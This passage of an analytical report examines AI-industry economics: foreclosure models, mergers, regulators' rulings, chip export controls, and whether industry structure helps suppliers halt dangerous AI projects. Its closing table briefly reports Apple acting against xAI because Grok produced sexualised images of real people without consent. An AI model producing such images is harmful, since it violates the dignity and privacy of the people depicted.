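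Rey and Tirole's argument depends on contract terms being secret. A published price per token that is the same for everyone removes most of the problem, and small application companies pay published prices. But OpenAI says it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners, so the argument applies best to the largest customers. The argument also assumes that customers cannot replace their supplier, but Besanson puts Anthropic's share of the market for model access by businesses at 32%, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at 20%.

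A refusal may also protect the supplier's original market, as Microsoft's treatment of Netscape did. An application company that controls which model its users see and begins to train its own could eventually replace its supplier, and Cursor was moving in that direction before SpaceX bought it. The Chicago argument excludes this possibility because it is based on the assumption that the supplier's monopoly is permanent.

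### Worse service instead of refusal

Besanson models a quieter kind of foreclosure, in which a developer keeps selling to rival applications but gives them slower answers, lower limits or fewer features than its own application gets. In the model, the quality of an application depends partly on this service and partly on the application company's own work. Rivals that get poor service may stop using the developer's model. The developer gives its own application better service than its rivals if

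α × m_U × s_U × [(1 − s_U) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that comes from the model's service |
| m_U | The developer's profit on each customer of its own application |
| s_U | Market share of the developer's application |
| s | Market share of each rival application |
| p | What a rival pays for access to the model |
| ρ | Probability that a rival uses the developer's model |
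| η | Percentage fall in that probability when service gets 1% worse |
| q | Level of service that rivals receive, from 0 to 1 |

The left side is the value of the customers the developer wins. Under the paper's assumptions about demand, a small improvement in the developer's own application raises its share in proportion to s_U × (1 − s_U), because new customers have to come from people who now use something else. A small deterioration in one rival raises the developer's share in proportion to s_U × s. Multiplying by α converts a change in service into a change in quality, and multiplying by m_U converts customers into profit. The right side is the API revenue the developer loses when q falls slightly. The probability that a rival stays falls at the rate ρ × η / q, and each departure costs the developer p.

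In an invented example, α is 0.8, m_U is 1, s_U is 0.5 and s is 0.1, so the left side of the condition is 0.24. If p is 0.07, ρ is 0.5, η is 0.4 and rivals receive service of 0.1, the right side is 0.14 and the condition holds. When the model's cost parameter is 1, the gap in service equals the difference between the two sides, 0.10, so the developer gives its own application service of 0.20 and its rivals 0.10. With the same market shares, the gap would disappear if the price of access rose to 0.24, because rivals would then be too valuable as customers to be given worse service.

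Of the 0.24 on the left side in this example, 0.20 comes from improving the developer's own application and only 0.04 from weakening a rival. Without the motive to weaken rivals, the developer would still give them service of only about 0.12. A measured gap in service would therefore be weak evidence of sabotage, because most of it could come from a company serving its own customers well.

The economic model includes only one AI developer, and Besanson acknowledges that competition among several needs a separate analysis. The parameter η captures some of the effect of competition, since it is high if a rival can easily switch to another AI model. Software that routes requests among developers makes switching easier. Besanson expects the problem to be worst where an application depends on one AI model's particular features.

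The paper's ranking of companies deserves less weight. The paper estimates a service gap of 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, using several values that are judgements, and calls the results illustrative. The formula cannot produce the Google figure from the stated inputs. With 0.8 for α, 0.4 for m_U and 20 rivals, the formula's left side is at most about 0.084 before subtracting the lost API revenue.

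Direct evidence that model developers favour their own applications is scarce. As of April 2026, Besanson had found no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than other tools built on its API. When developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse, Anthropic denied deliberately moving computing power away from it. Outsiders could not have told such a move from an ordinary shortage of chips. Researchers could test for favouritism by sending identical requests through a developer's own application and through its API for several months. Besanson's "Neutral Inference" proposal for regulation would rely on this kind of audit.

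In one extension of the model, a supplier treats customers well while they are choosing it and worse once switching has become expensive. If switching costs an application company $10 million, the supplier can worsen its service until the company is almost $10 million worse off than it would be elsewhere. In another extension, a developer withholds its strongest model from some customers. Because Claude Mythos Preview can find security flaws, Anthropic restricted it to about a dozen partners, including its competitors Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's refusal to supply Astra to Cursor looks more commercially motivated, although OpenAI also cited its responsibility for how others use a more capable model.

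### When joining a model and an application helps users

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) examines whether users gain if a model developer and an application company merge. In the first period it considers, the application company can use only one developer's model. The company pays a fee per unit of use and spends money adapting the model to its users' needs. In the second, a new developer offers a competing model.

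Two kinds of knowledge affect the choice between the first developer's model and the newcomer's. Public knowledge, such as technical details that the first developer has published, makes both models easier to adapt. Experience with the first model, such as knowing how it fails and which instructions suit it, is useless with another model and grows with use. Xu and colleagues call the strength of this effect k.

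A merger, the old remedy for double marginalization, removes the fee between the two companies, so the application company adapts the model more thoroughly from the start. But in the main version of the economic model, the merged company can never use the newcomer's AI model. Whether this restriction hurts the company depends on the strength of learning, k, because with strong learning its own AI model becomes cheaper to adapt than any alternative.

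The table applies the paper's formulas to the values in the paper's illustrations. If the companies stay separate, the application company switches to the newcomer in all three rows, and the results do not depend on k.

| Strength of learning, k | Joint profit, separate | Joint profit, merged | Benefit to users, separate | Benefit to users, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 103.8 | 39.1 |
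| 0.15 | 43.4 | 45.9 | 103.8 | 92.9 |
| 0.19 | 43.4 | 49.8 | 103.8 | 113.0 |

A merger hurts both the companies and their users when there is no learning, and helps both when k is 0.19. The middle row matters most for policy, because the companies would want to merge even though their users would lose. In this example, that is true for every k between about 0.12 and 0.17, so two companies' decision to merge does not show that their customers will benefit.

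Nobody has measured k for coding tools. Xu and colleagues propose measuring it by giving the same new task to teams with different amounts of experience and comparing how much work each team needs with the familiar model and with an unfamiliar one. Cursor offered several developers' models for years, which suggests that learning specific to one model was not very strong. But Cursor's record of which suggestions users accept may be more useful for training a model than for choosing one, and the paper by Xu and colleagues leaves out improvements to the model itself.

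The assumption that a merged company uses only its own model also fits Cursor imperfectly, because SpaceX kept Claude available. When Xu and colleagues allow the merged company to use the newcomer for part of its work, users do better than if the newcomer were shut out completely. However, they assume this access is the merged company's choice, and in Cursor's case OpenAI withdrew its own models. A buyer may therefore lose access to other models it wanted to keep because of a merger. IDC adds that OpenAI's departure gives SpaceX more reason to improve Grok, which could eventually add a competitor in models.

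### Several suppliers and shared interfaces

Offering models from several suppliers protected Cursor from OpenAI's decision. If Cursor's revenue were spread like its traffic, OpenAI's models would account for about $130 million of it a year, and the part that went to OpenAI would be less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue. Neither company depended heavily on the other. Losing Claude would probably have been much worse for Cursor, since having five suppliers offers little protection if most users choose one of them.

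Contracts also matter when a supplier drops a customer. Windsurf had less than five days to adjust in 2025, while Cursor was promised 76 days. European rules on switching cloud providers would not have helped either company, because they protect customers who leave a supplier, not those a supplier drops, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

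Shared interfaces make it easier for application makers to keep several suppliers. Many model developers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so an application maker can often switch models by changing an address and a model name. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a shared interface for the tools that models use. The owner of a database, for example, writes a small program called an MCP server, which lists the operations the database supports and the information each one needs. The application passes this list to the model. If the model outputs a search request, the application sends it to the server and returns the result to the model.

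OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025, and Anthropic transferred it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation that December. A company that changes models no longer has to rebuild its connections, but it still has to rewrite instructions and test the results, since MCP does not make two models behave alike. This work is what Xu and colleagues mean by model-specific experience.

MCP also makes application companies easier to replace. Customers used to have a reason to stay with an application that was already connected to their documents and databases. Now a customer that has set up MCP servers for Cursor can connect them to Claude Code or Codex with little extra work. The protocol therefore weakens model developers' hold over applications as well as applications' hold over their users, and it is unclear which effect is larger. Anthropic, which sells both models and applications, could expect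 to win users from other applications even while it gave up some of its hold over the applications that use its models.

### Open-weight models and Meta's change of course

An open-weight model limits what a supplier can charge, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a customer has already downloaded. The better the open-weight model, the lower the limit. Suppose, in the example above, that an application company can run an open-weight model for 20 per unit, but its customers value the result at 10 less than the better model's. The company will pay at most 30 for the better model, half the monopoly price of 60. If customers value the result at least 40 less, the limit is 60 or more, and the open-weight model does not lower the developer's price. An application company can narrow the quality gap with its own training, as Cursor did with Composer 2.

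Adapting open-weight models is common. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Many of these are experiments, and the count does not measure how many applications use them. In July a group of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued in a public letter that open weights help customers avoid dependence on one supplier and keep control of the knowledge they build up. Some signatories sell computing to people who run such models, so they also had a commercial interest.

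This protection lasts only as long as somebody keeps releasing the weights of good models. Meta was the best-known American company doing so. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that releasing its Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models was not its business. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology, as Meta's applications had depended on Apple's phones. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta introduced its Muse Spark model through its own applications and an API, but did not release the weights.

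Xu and colleagues offer one explanation of why a developer might become less open. If learning is weak, the developer in their model publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that its customer will leave. As learning becomes stronger, the customer becomes worth keeping, so the developer publishes less to make a rival's model harder to adopt. When learning is stronger still, the developer can charge less and publish somewhat more, because the customer's experience is enough to stop it from leaving. Meta's change resembles the step from the first strategy to the second. But Meta had made Llama free for most uses, so the paper's model fits Meta much less well than it fits Alibaba, which releases weights and sells hosting for the same models. A simpler explanation is that a company that has started to sell access to its best model has less reason to give it away.

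Existing Llama models remain available, but an application company that wants a newer open-weight base has to look elsewhere, often to China, as Cursor did for Composer 2. By the time Cursor made its agreement with SpaceX, it had several suppliers and its own model, which suggests that fear of losing a supplier was not its main reason for giving up its independence. In its announcements, Cursor stressed computing power for training, which a shared interface or free model weights do not provide.

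## Governments and the structure of the industry, 2022 to 2026

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor was a vertical merger, and competition authorities can block such mergers. In February 2022, Nvidia abandoned one of the largest, its $40 billion purchase of Arm, because authorities opposed it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued because Nvidia's competitors also used Arm's processor designs. As Arm's owner, Nvidia could have given them worse terms or learned from the plans they shared with Arm. In the AI boom that followed, large companies more often took minority stakes, signed long contracts or hired a competitor's staff. Authorities then had to decide whether such deals were mergers.

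### The American study of cloud partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which described three possible harms. A cloud company might keep computing capacity or engineers from developers other than its partner. The partner might find it too expensive to leave. And the cloud company might use what it learned from its partner to build competing models.

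The documents supported the third concern most strongly. One cloud company could track its partner's revenue weekly, and one described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for planning its data centres and chips. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and at least one saw the partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were good enough. In some cases, one partner's engineers worked inside the other company.

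The evidence on lock-in was more mixed. OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud at the time, while Anthropic used two clouds. One contract effectively barred a developer from releasing a new model before its partner's cloud had it, or from selling much better models directly than it offered through that cloud. In another document, relevant to hold-up, one cloud company reasoned that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its partner failed, so it did not regard the investment as useful only to that partner.

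The staff also recorded benefits, such as discounted computing and one participant's estimate that joint chip design had improved performance for the price. They made no finding that anyone had broken the law. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication but advised readers to skip the chapter on possible harms, because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. His objection to the forecasts is fair, but it does not affect what the documents showed. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after the statement. Since then, OpenAI has gained the right to use any cloud, which weakens the concern about lock-in, but Anthropic still warns investors about how much its suppliers learn about it.

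### Britain's merger decisions

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined more of these deals than any other authority. In April 2024 it described an "interconnected web" of over 90 partnerships and worried that a few companies controlled both the inputs for models and the routes to customers. That July it issued a joint warning with the European Commission and the two American antitrust agencies, according to JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024).

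The CMA can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, or that turns such influence into control. The deal must also pass a size test. The CMA considered five AI deals and did not take any of them to an in-depth investigation.

| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024: not a reviewable merger | Mistral did not depend on Microsoft |
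| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: a merger, approved | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: not reviewable | Too little business in Britain |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024: not reviewable | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: not reviewable | Influence, but no new control |

The last case began after Sam Altman's dismissal and return in 2023, because Microsoft's part in his return suggested that it might control OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* describes a concern that Microsoft could keep OpenAI's models from rivals in cloud computing and office software. It also raises the possibility that Microsoft might affect competition among sellers of accelerators, for whom OpenAI was an important customer.

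The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, partly because OpenAI had just become freer to buy computing elsewhere. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence since 2019. Gaining that influence was the most important step in law, but the CMA generally has only four months to act after a merger becomes known, and by 2023 that period had long passed. A company can therefore build up influence and face review only if it gains control. The CMA never decided whether the partnership harmed competition, and it said its decision did not mean there were no concerns.

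A critic told the BBC that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the regulator. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* points out that the CMA had reached similar decisions in 2024 under its previous chair, so the timing gives this claim only limited support. As of June 2026, the CMA's case page showed no updates since the full decision of April 2025.

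The Inflection case set a more useful precedent. Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team and taken a non-exclusive licence to its technology, without buying the company. The CMA held in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* that this was a merger, and that hiring a team with the right knowledge might count as one even without other assets. It approved the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few users and competitors did not regard it as a threat.

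The CMA's Amazon decision depended on figures that soon went out of date. Tech Monitor reports that Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million and that the two companies together supplied less than 25% of any product in Britain. The turnover threshold has since risen to £100 million. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would exceed that threshold if 0.25% of its revenue came from Britain. The CMA would still have to show that a new investment gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic.

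### The European Commission, Run:ai and Groq

In June 2024, the European Commission decided that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI. That September, it had to drop its review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection after the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities could not ask the Commission to review deals they had no power to review themselves.

Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, for a reported $700 million, was also below the EU's thresholds for merger review, but Italy had the power to review small deals and referred it to the European Commission. Run:ai's software divides a company's accelerators among its computing jobs. The Commission considered whether Nvidia might make its GPUs work badly with competing software, or make Run:ai work badly with competing chips. It found that Nvidia probably dominated the market for data-centre GPUs, but that customers had good alternatives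 to Run:ai and could keep using them with Nvidia's chips. It approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia completed the purchase that month and later released part of the software as open source. The Commission's reasoning would be harder to apply to Hugging Face, which has millions of users.

Nvidia's deal with the chip company Groq in December 2025 followed the Inflection pattern. For a reported $20 billion, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology for running models and hired its founder and other senior staff, while Groq stayed in business as a separate company. The possible harm is horizontal, since Groq's chips competed with Nvidia's for this work. The deal looks like a merger by the CMA's reasoning, and Nvidia's market share would make it harder to approve than Microsoft's hiring from Inflection. American rules on notifying mergers fit such deals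 poorly, and Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC would examine whether companies were using these deals to avoid review. Nvidia presented a product based on Groq's design in March 2026. A remedy is harder to design once the buyer has built the technology into its own systems.

The Commission's most direct foreclosure case in AI concerns applications. In December 2025 it began investigating Meta for barring other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service while keeping its own assistant there. Meta later offered competitors access in Europe for a fee. The dispute then shifted from whether Meta must give them access to how much it may charge, a question that eventually arises with any duty to supply.

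### Separate owners for separate layers

Merger control applies only to new combinations. Google already has businesses at every level from chip design to applications, and separating them would take a court order or a new law. The American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed such a law in 2024, modelled on rules that once kept railways out of the businesses whose goods they carried. It might require a cloud company to sell its model developer, or a model developer to sell its applications, so that the supplier would have no reason to favour one customer's business as its own.

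Separation can bring back a second markup, which raised the price from 60 to 80 in the earlier example of double marginalization. Separation also makes co-design depend on contracts. Amazon and Anthropic design chips together as separate companies, but Amazon owns part of Anthropic and has a ten-year order from it, and a strict law might forbid the shareholding. Besanson treats separation as a last resort because it destroys the savings from running several layers together. Nobody has measured how much of Google's advantage requires common ownership. Since Claude runs on four companies' chips, the loss from separation may be smaller than integrated companies suggest.

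A more serious drawback is that separation would stop companies in one layer from entering a concentrated layer next to it. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have designed its Jalapeño chip, and Cursor could not have trained its Composer model. Those projects gave OpenAI an alternative to Nvidia and Cursor an alternative to Anthropic. A break-up by itself adds no competitor in any layer, and the split of Microsoft proposed in 2000 would not have added one either.

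### Equal service and common carriage

Equal-access duties limit how an integrated company treats competitors that buy from it, without restricting what it owns. The most detailed proposal for AI is Neutral Inference, which Besanson and Marcelo Celani, economists in Buenos Aires, published in February 2026. It would cover a model developer only if other companies rely on its service for their products and cannot switch cheaply, if it competes with those products, and if it can make their service worse without changing its prices.

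Such a developer would have three duties. It would have to give comparable customers service about as good as its own applications receive, and offer them fair and non-discriminatory terms. When its assistant chooses among outside tools or services, the developer would have to record which ones were eligible, which one the assistant chose, and whether a commercial relationship affected the choice. Besanson later added a fourth duty for developers that restrict their strongest models. These developers would have to publish their reasons, admit every customer with a comparable need, and state the conditions for wider release. He judged that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview met these requirements in April 2026.

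An auditor would check whether a developer serves competitors as well as its own application by comparing requests from both over seven days, in the same region and at the same load and price tier. One measure is the time within which the developer answers 95% of requests. If that time is 2.0 seconds for its own application and 2.4 seconds for a competitor, the 20% gap exceeds the suggested limit of about 15%, and the developer would have to justify it. At 2.2 seconds for the competitor, the gap would be 10%, and the developer would not have to justify it.

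This is hard to measure fairly. The developer's application adds its own instructions, searches and stored results, which an outside customer does not get through the API. It may also be faster because it runs in the same building as the model. The auditor has to decide which of these differences are good engineering and which are favouritism. A developer that recognised the auditor's account could also give it unusually good service.

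Besanson accepts that the rule should tolerate some difference, because a company that could never gain from its own infrastructure would invest less in it. He suggests a tolerance of 10–15%, which is his judgement rather than a result of his model. He also lists four conditions for imposing the duties, including a measured gap in service. He concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all four, but he modelled their gaps rather than measuring them. He also relies on assumed values when he estimates that unequal service costs users $35–95 billion a year. For now, the proposal is more useful as a plan for collecting evidence than as a basis for deciding which companies are at fault.

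A narrower duty could avoid much of the measurement problem. One cloud company in the FTC study asked its partner for equal treatment in release dates, features, prices and the pay of sales staff. Outsiders can check release dates and features fairly easily, so a law could start with those, though it wouldn't cover a developer that quietly slowed its competitors down.

Common carriage goes further by requiring a company to serve anyone who pays its published price and accepts reasonable terms, as traditional telephone companies must. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have dropped Cursor just because SpaceX bought it. But developers also refuse customers to prevent misuse, and a developer with too few chips would still have to decide which customers wait. American courts are unlikely to create this duty themselves. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that forced sharing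 can discourage investment and that courts are badly placed to set the terms.

Equal terms can raise prices if a supplier has no competitors. In the example based on Rey and Tirole's argument, secret deals pushed a monopolist's price down from 60 to about 47. If the law required one public contract for everyone, each buyer would know that no competitor was getting a better deal, and the supplier could bring the price back to 60. The danger is smaller with three large developers competing for business customers, but it is a reason to examine prices as well as whether terms are equal.

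### Interfaces and public computing

Interoperability rules are meant to make suppliers easier to replace. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers and bans switching charges from January 2027. In January 2026 the European Commission began specifying how Google must let competing AI services use the Android features that Gemini uses.

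A compulsory interface can slow improvements that change several layers at once, such as Apple's fingerprint reader. Opening protected functions to outsiders can also create security risks. AI companies adopted MCP although no law required it, so rules are most useful where the leading company gains from staying closed, as Nvidia does with its CUDA licence.

Public computing gives researchers and small companies access to machines that do not belong to a competitor. These projects are usually small. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, while Claude runs on a million or more Trainium2 chips. Governments also tend to buy from Nvidia, which adds to demand in one of the industry's most concentrated layers. Chinese cities subsidise computing instead. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing provides 100 million yuan a year and pays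 up to 30% of a company's computing costs, while Shenzhen provides 500 million and pays up to half.

Their economic model compares subsidies with policies that increase competition among applications. In it, one developer sells access to its AI model to two application companies, which improve it by fine-tuning it (training it further) on their own data. More data makes a product better, but the cost rises with the square of the amount of data. The developer pays for the computing and charges for fine-tuning and use, while the application companies pay to prepare the data.

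Stronger price competition makes applications cheaper, but their makers also gain less from improving them, so they fine-tune less. The table shows solutions to the paper's equations for invented values, with strong price competition twice as intense as weak and high costs double the low ones. Consumer surplus is the value customers get beyond what they pay.

| Computing and data costs | Price competition | Quality added by fine-tuning | Price | Consumer surplus |
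|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Low | Strong | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| High | Weak | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| High | Strong | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.19 |

When costs are low, application companies do a lot of fine-tuning. Price competition makes them do less of it, and customers lose more from the lower quality than they save from the lower price. When costs are high, the companies do little fine-tuning anyway, so customers lose little quality and benefit overall from the lower price.

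By contrast, a government subsidy that covers half the computing cost in the weak-competition cases gives customers about $1.10 of benefit per dollar spent when that cost is low and $0.73 when it is high. This is partly because expensive data preparation stops companies from making much use of cheaper computing. As computing costs fall, policies that encourage price competition may therefore stop helping customers, while subsidies may become worthwhile.

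Qian and colleagues also found that, in their model, stronger competition on quality always benefits customers, whatever the level of costs. It also reduces what application companies earn and increases what the AI developer earns. A government could encourage this competition by punishing false claims about what AI products can do. The results cannot settle the argument over separation or equal service, because Qian and colleagues assumed that the developer has no competitors and sells no applications of its own.

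### Chip controls and Huawei

Export controls have probably changed the structure of China's AI industry more than competition law has changed America's. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of accelerators that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower links, and a year later the US government banned those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less computing power but fast memory, so it was still useful for running models.

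The rules for such chips then changed repeatedly. The US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 it made the stronger H200 eligible for sale, case by case. Chinese officials meanwhile discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. A Chinese developer that adapted its models to Nvidia's hardware could therefore lose its supply through a decision in Washington or Beijing, and no contract with Nvidia could prevent this kind of hold-up.

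Many Chinese developers had kept access to Nvidia's chips by renting them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule makes Chinese chips more attractive even to developers that never imported Nvidia's.

Huawei offers the most complete replacement. It designs the Ascend accelerators, the CANN software that programs them and the MindSpore framework, runs a cloud business, and trains its own Pangu models. American rules cut it off from TSMC in 2020, so it now relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Huawei has also announced its own high-speed memory, a part that most accelerator designers buy from other companies. The German steelmakers Stigler described bought coal mines for a similar reason,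 to escape a cartel that controlled their supply.

US export controls only partly explain why Chinese technology companies design their own AI chips. Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba all announced AI chips in 2018 or 2019, before the United States restricted accelerators, and Google and Amazon built their own without that pressure. The controls mainly gave Chinese chips customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia's. Those customers matter because chip designs and their software both need many users.

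Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced accelerators had fallen from 95% to zero. He was arguing against export controls and describing new sales after H20 shipments had stopped. IDC estimated that over the whole of 2025, Nvidia supplied a little over half of the accelerators in China and Chinese companies supplied about 40%, roughly half of which came from Huawei.

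Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that its CloudMatrix system, with 384 Ascend 910C chips, could do about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, which has 72 GPUs. Each Huawei chip did less than a third as much as one of those GPUs, and the system needed 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. The extra electricity is less of a disadvantage in China, which has been adding power stations quickly, than in a country short of power. Huawei also has to develop the chips, optical links and software together, so in this case integration partly replaces better manufacturing.

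These are peak figures, and software determines how much of the peak a developer can use. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a Pangu model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips, using 30% of their theoretical computing power. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed, and returned to Nvidia's chips for training. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, released an image model trained entirely on Ascend chips in January 2026. DeepSeek's V4 models, released that April, are suited to both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training one, because it needs less coordination among thousands of chips and less work is lost when a fault occurs. Huawei also began opening CANN's code in 2025, which should help developers find and fix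 problems themselves.

Trade and competition rules can contradict each other. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The United States later banned some of those sales. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the country's antitrust law and the conditions of the approval.

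### Selling an American stack abroad

The United States also wants other countries to buy American AI. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to export "full-stack" packages. Groups of companies propose the packages, which must include chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government can offer the groups it selects loans, loan guarantees and other support.

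The companies in a package do not need a common owner, so the programme encourages integration by contract. This suits a government that wants a working service but has few engineers to assemble one, and lets American suppliers compete with Huawei, which can offer most of the parts itself. An integrated company such as Google can supply most of a package alone, while a specialist needs partners. A buyer that accepts the whole package may find it harder to later replace a single layer, especially if the financing covers all of them.

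G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promised to remove Huawei's equipment as it sought closer ties with American suppliers, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In 2025 G42 agreed to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, with chips from Nvidia. The project needed American export licences, so the whole arrangement depended on Washington's approval, including the parts that chip export rules don't cover.

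## Which structure makes AI easier to slow or supervise

Some researchers who worry about dangerous AI want chip and cloud companies to be able to refuse to supply a developer about to train a model that could cause a catastrophe. Export licences give the US government similar power over foreign data centres. Whether a refusal would work depends on how many companies operate in each layer and who owns them.

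### Merging rivals and separating layers

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a short essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that AI is easiest to slow if rivals merge within each layer and no company owns several layers. Developers that fear being overtaken may take less care, so having fewer competitors should make them more cautious. According to the essay, AI development is probably not a race, but companies may hurry anyway if they believe it is.

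The essay then describes a hypothetical industry of five companies. One makes GPUs, one writes operating systems, one collects training data, one trains base models and one fine-tunes them. None has a competitor, so if one decides that AI has become frightening and stops cooperating, the others cannot replace it. That company probably couldn't end development, because the others could still find other ways to make progress, but it could slow them down. If one company owned all five layers, the race would be over, but everything would depend on how cautious that company was.

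Competition authorities usually treat vertical mergers more leniently than horizontal ones. AI Impacts would reverse this for a technology that might kill large numbers of people, because faster progress, normally a benefit of competition, could then be harmful.

### The chance that somebody acts

Suppose each of the five companies has a 20% chance of restricting a dangerous project. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one restricts it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If they all make the same decision, the chance is 20%, the same as with a single integrated company. If they follow a common judgement half the time and decide independently otherwise, the chance is 44%.

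These figures assume one company per layer. If a layer has two, a developer refused by one can buy from the other, so both have to refuse. The table shows the chance that a dangerous project is blocked in at least one layer.

| Structure | Companies decide independently | All decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, one company in each | 67% | 20% |
| Five layers, two companies in each | 18% | 20% |
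| Five layers, three companies in each | 4% | 20% |
| One company that owns all five layers | 20% | 20% |
| Three companies that each own all five layers | 0.8% | 20% |

Keeping layers separate therefore helps a lot only if the companies within each layer have already merged. With two competitors in each layer, an industry with separate layers does slightly worse than a single integrated company.

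Few layers of the real industry have only one supplier. ASML is the clearest example, in lithography machines, and TSMC comes close in the most advanced chip manufacturing. If either refused to supply its customers, fewer chips would be made in future, but existing ones would keep running. Anthropic uses four companies' chips and several companies' data centres, so a refusal by one supplier would probably delay it but not stop it.

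When companies agree, action is more likely where a layer has several competitors and less likely where each layer has only one company. A safety test that all cloud companies trusted could therefore make them more likely to refuse the same project, without a merger.

More gatekeepers also mean more interruptions unrelated to safety. If each of five suppliers independently had a 10% chance of cutting a developer off in a given year for commercial reasons, the chance of at least one interruption would be 41%. Developers respond by finding second suppliers or making the input themselves, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño, and each step weakens a gatekeeper.

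### Whether gatekeepers decide independently

Suppliers and developers have strong financial reasons to keep projects going. Cen and colleagues found reports of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in all 48 months they covered, and ties between Google and Anthropic in 44. Some of the money travels in loops. Microsoft invested in G42, G42 helped found the investment company MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. A supplier in such a loop would lose sales and the value of its shares if it stopped a project. These ties make 67% look too high even for an industry with one company per layer, though they don't prove that companies would all make the same decision in an emergency.

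In May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic a data centre called Colossus 1, with roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, claimed the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the announcement did not mention this right and that it might not be in the contract. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm.

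Using the right would be expensive. An analyst told Roytburg that the lease would bring in $3–4 billion a year, more than $2.5 billion of it cash profit, because SpaceX had already built the data centre. The business has since grown. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that such rentals now provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

Investors have discussed SpaceX's power over Anthropic mainly as a way to raise prices. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested in November that SpaceX could end the agreement during a shortage and sign a new one at two or three times the price. Musk replied that either company can end the agreement. Ending it would also be a slow safety measure, because it requires 90 days' notice.

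### Why suppliers have restricted developers

Several companies have restricted a developer or an application since 2025, and one government did so after a supplier's warning.

| Who acted | Who lost access or faced a threat | Main reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Windsurf | Competition with OpenAI, and scarce computing |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Cursor | Distrust of its new owner, SpaceX |
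| Google | Users of OpenClaw, an AI agent program | Their heavy use was slowing the service for others |
| Apple, 2026 | xAI | Grok was producing sexualised images of real people without their consent |
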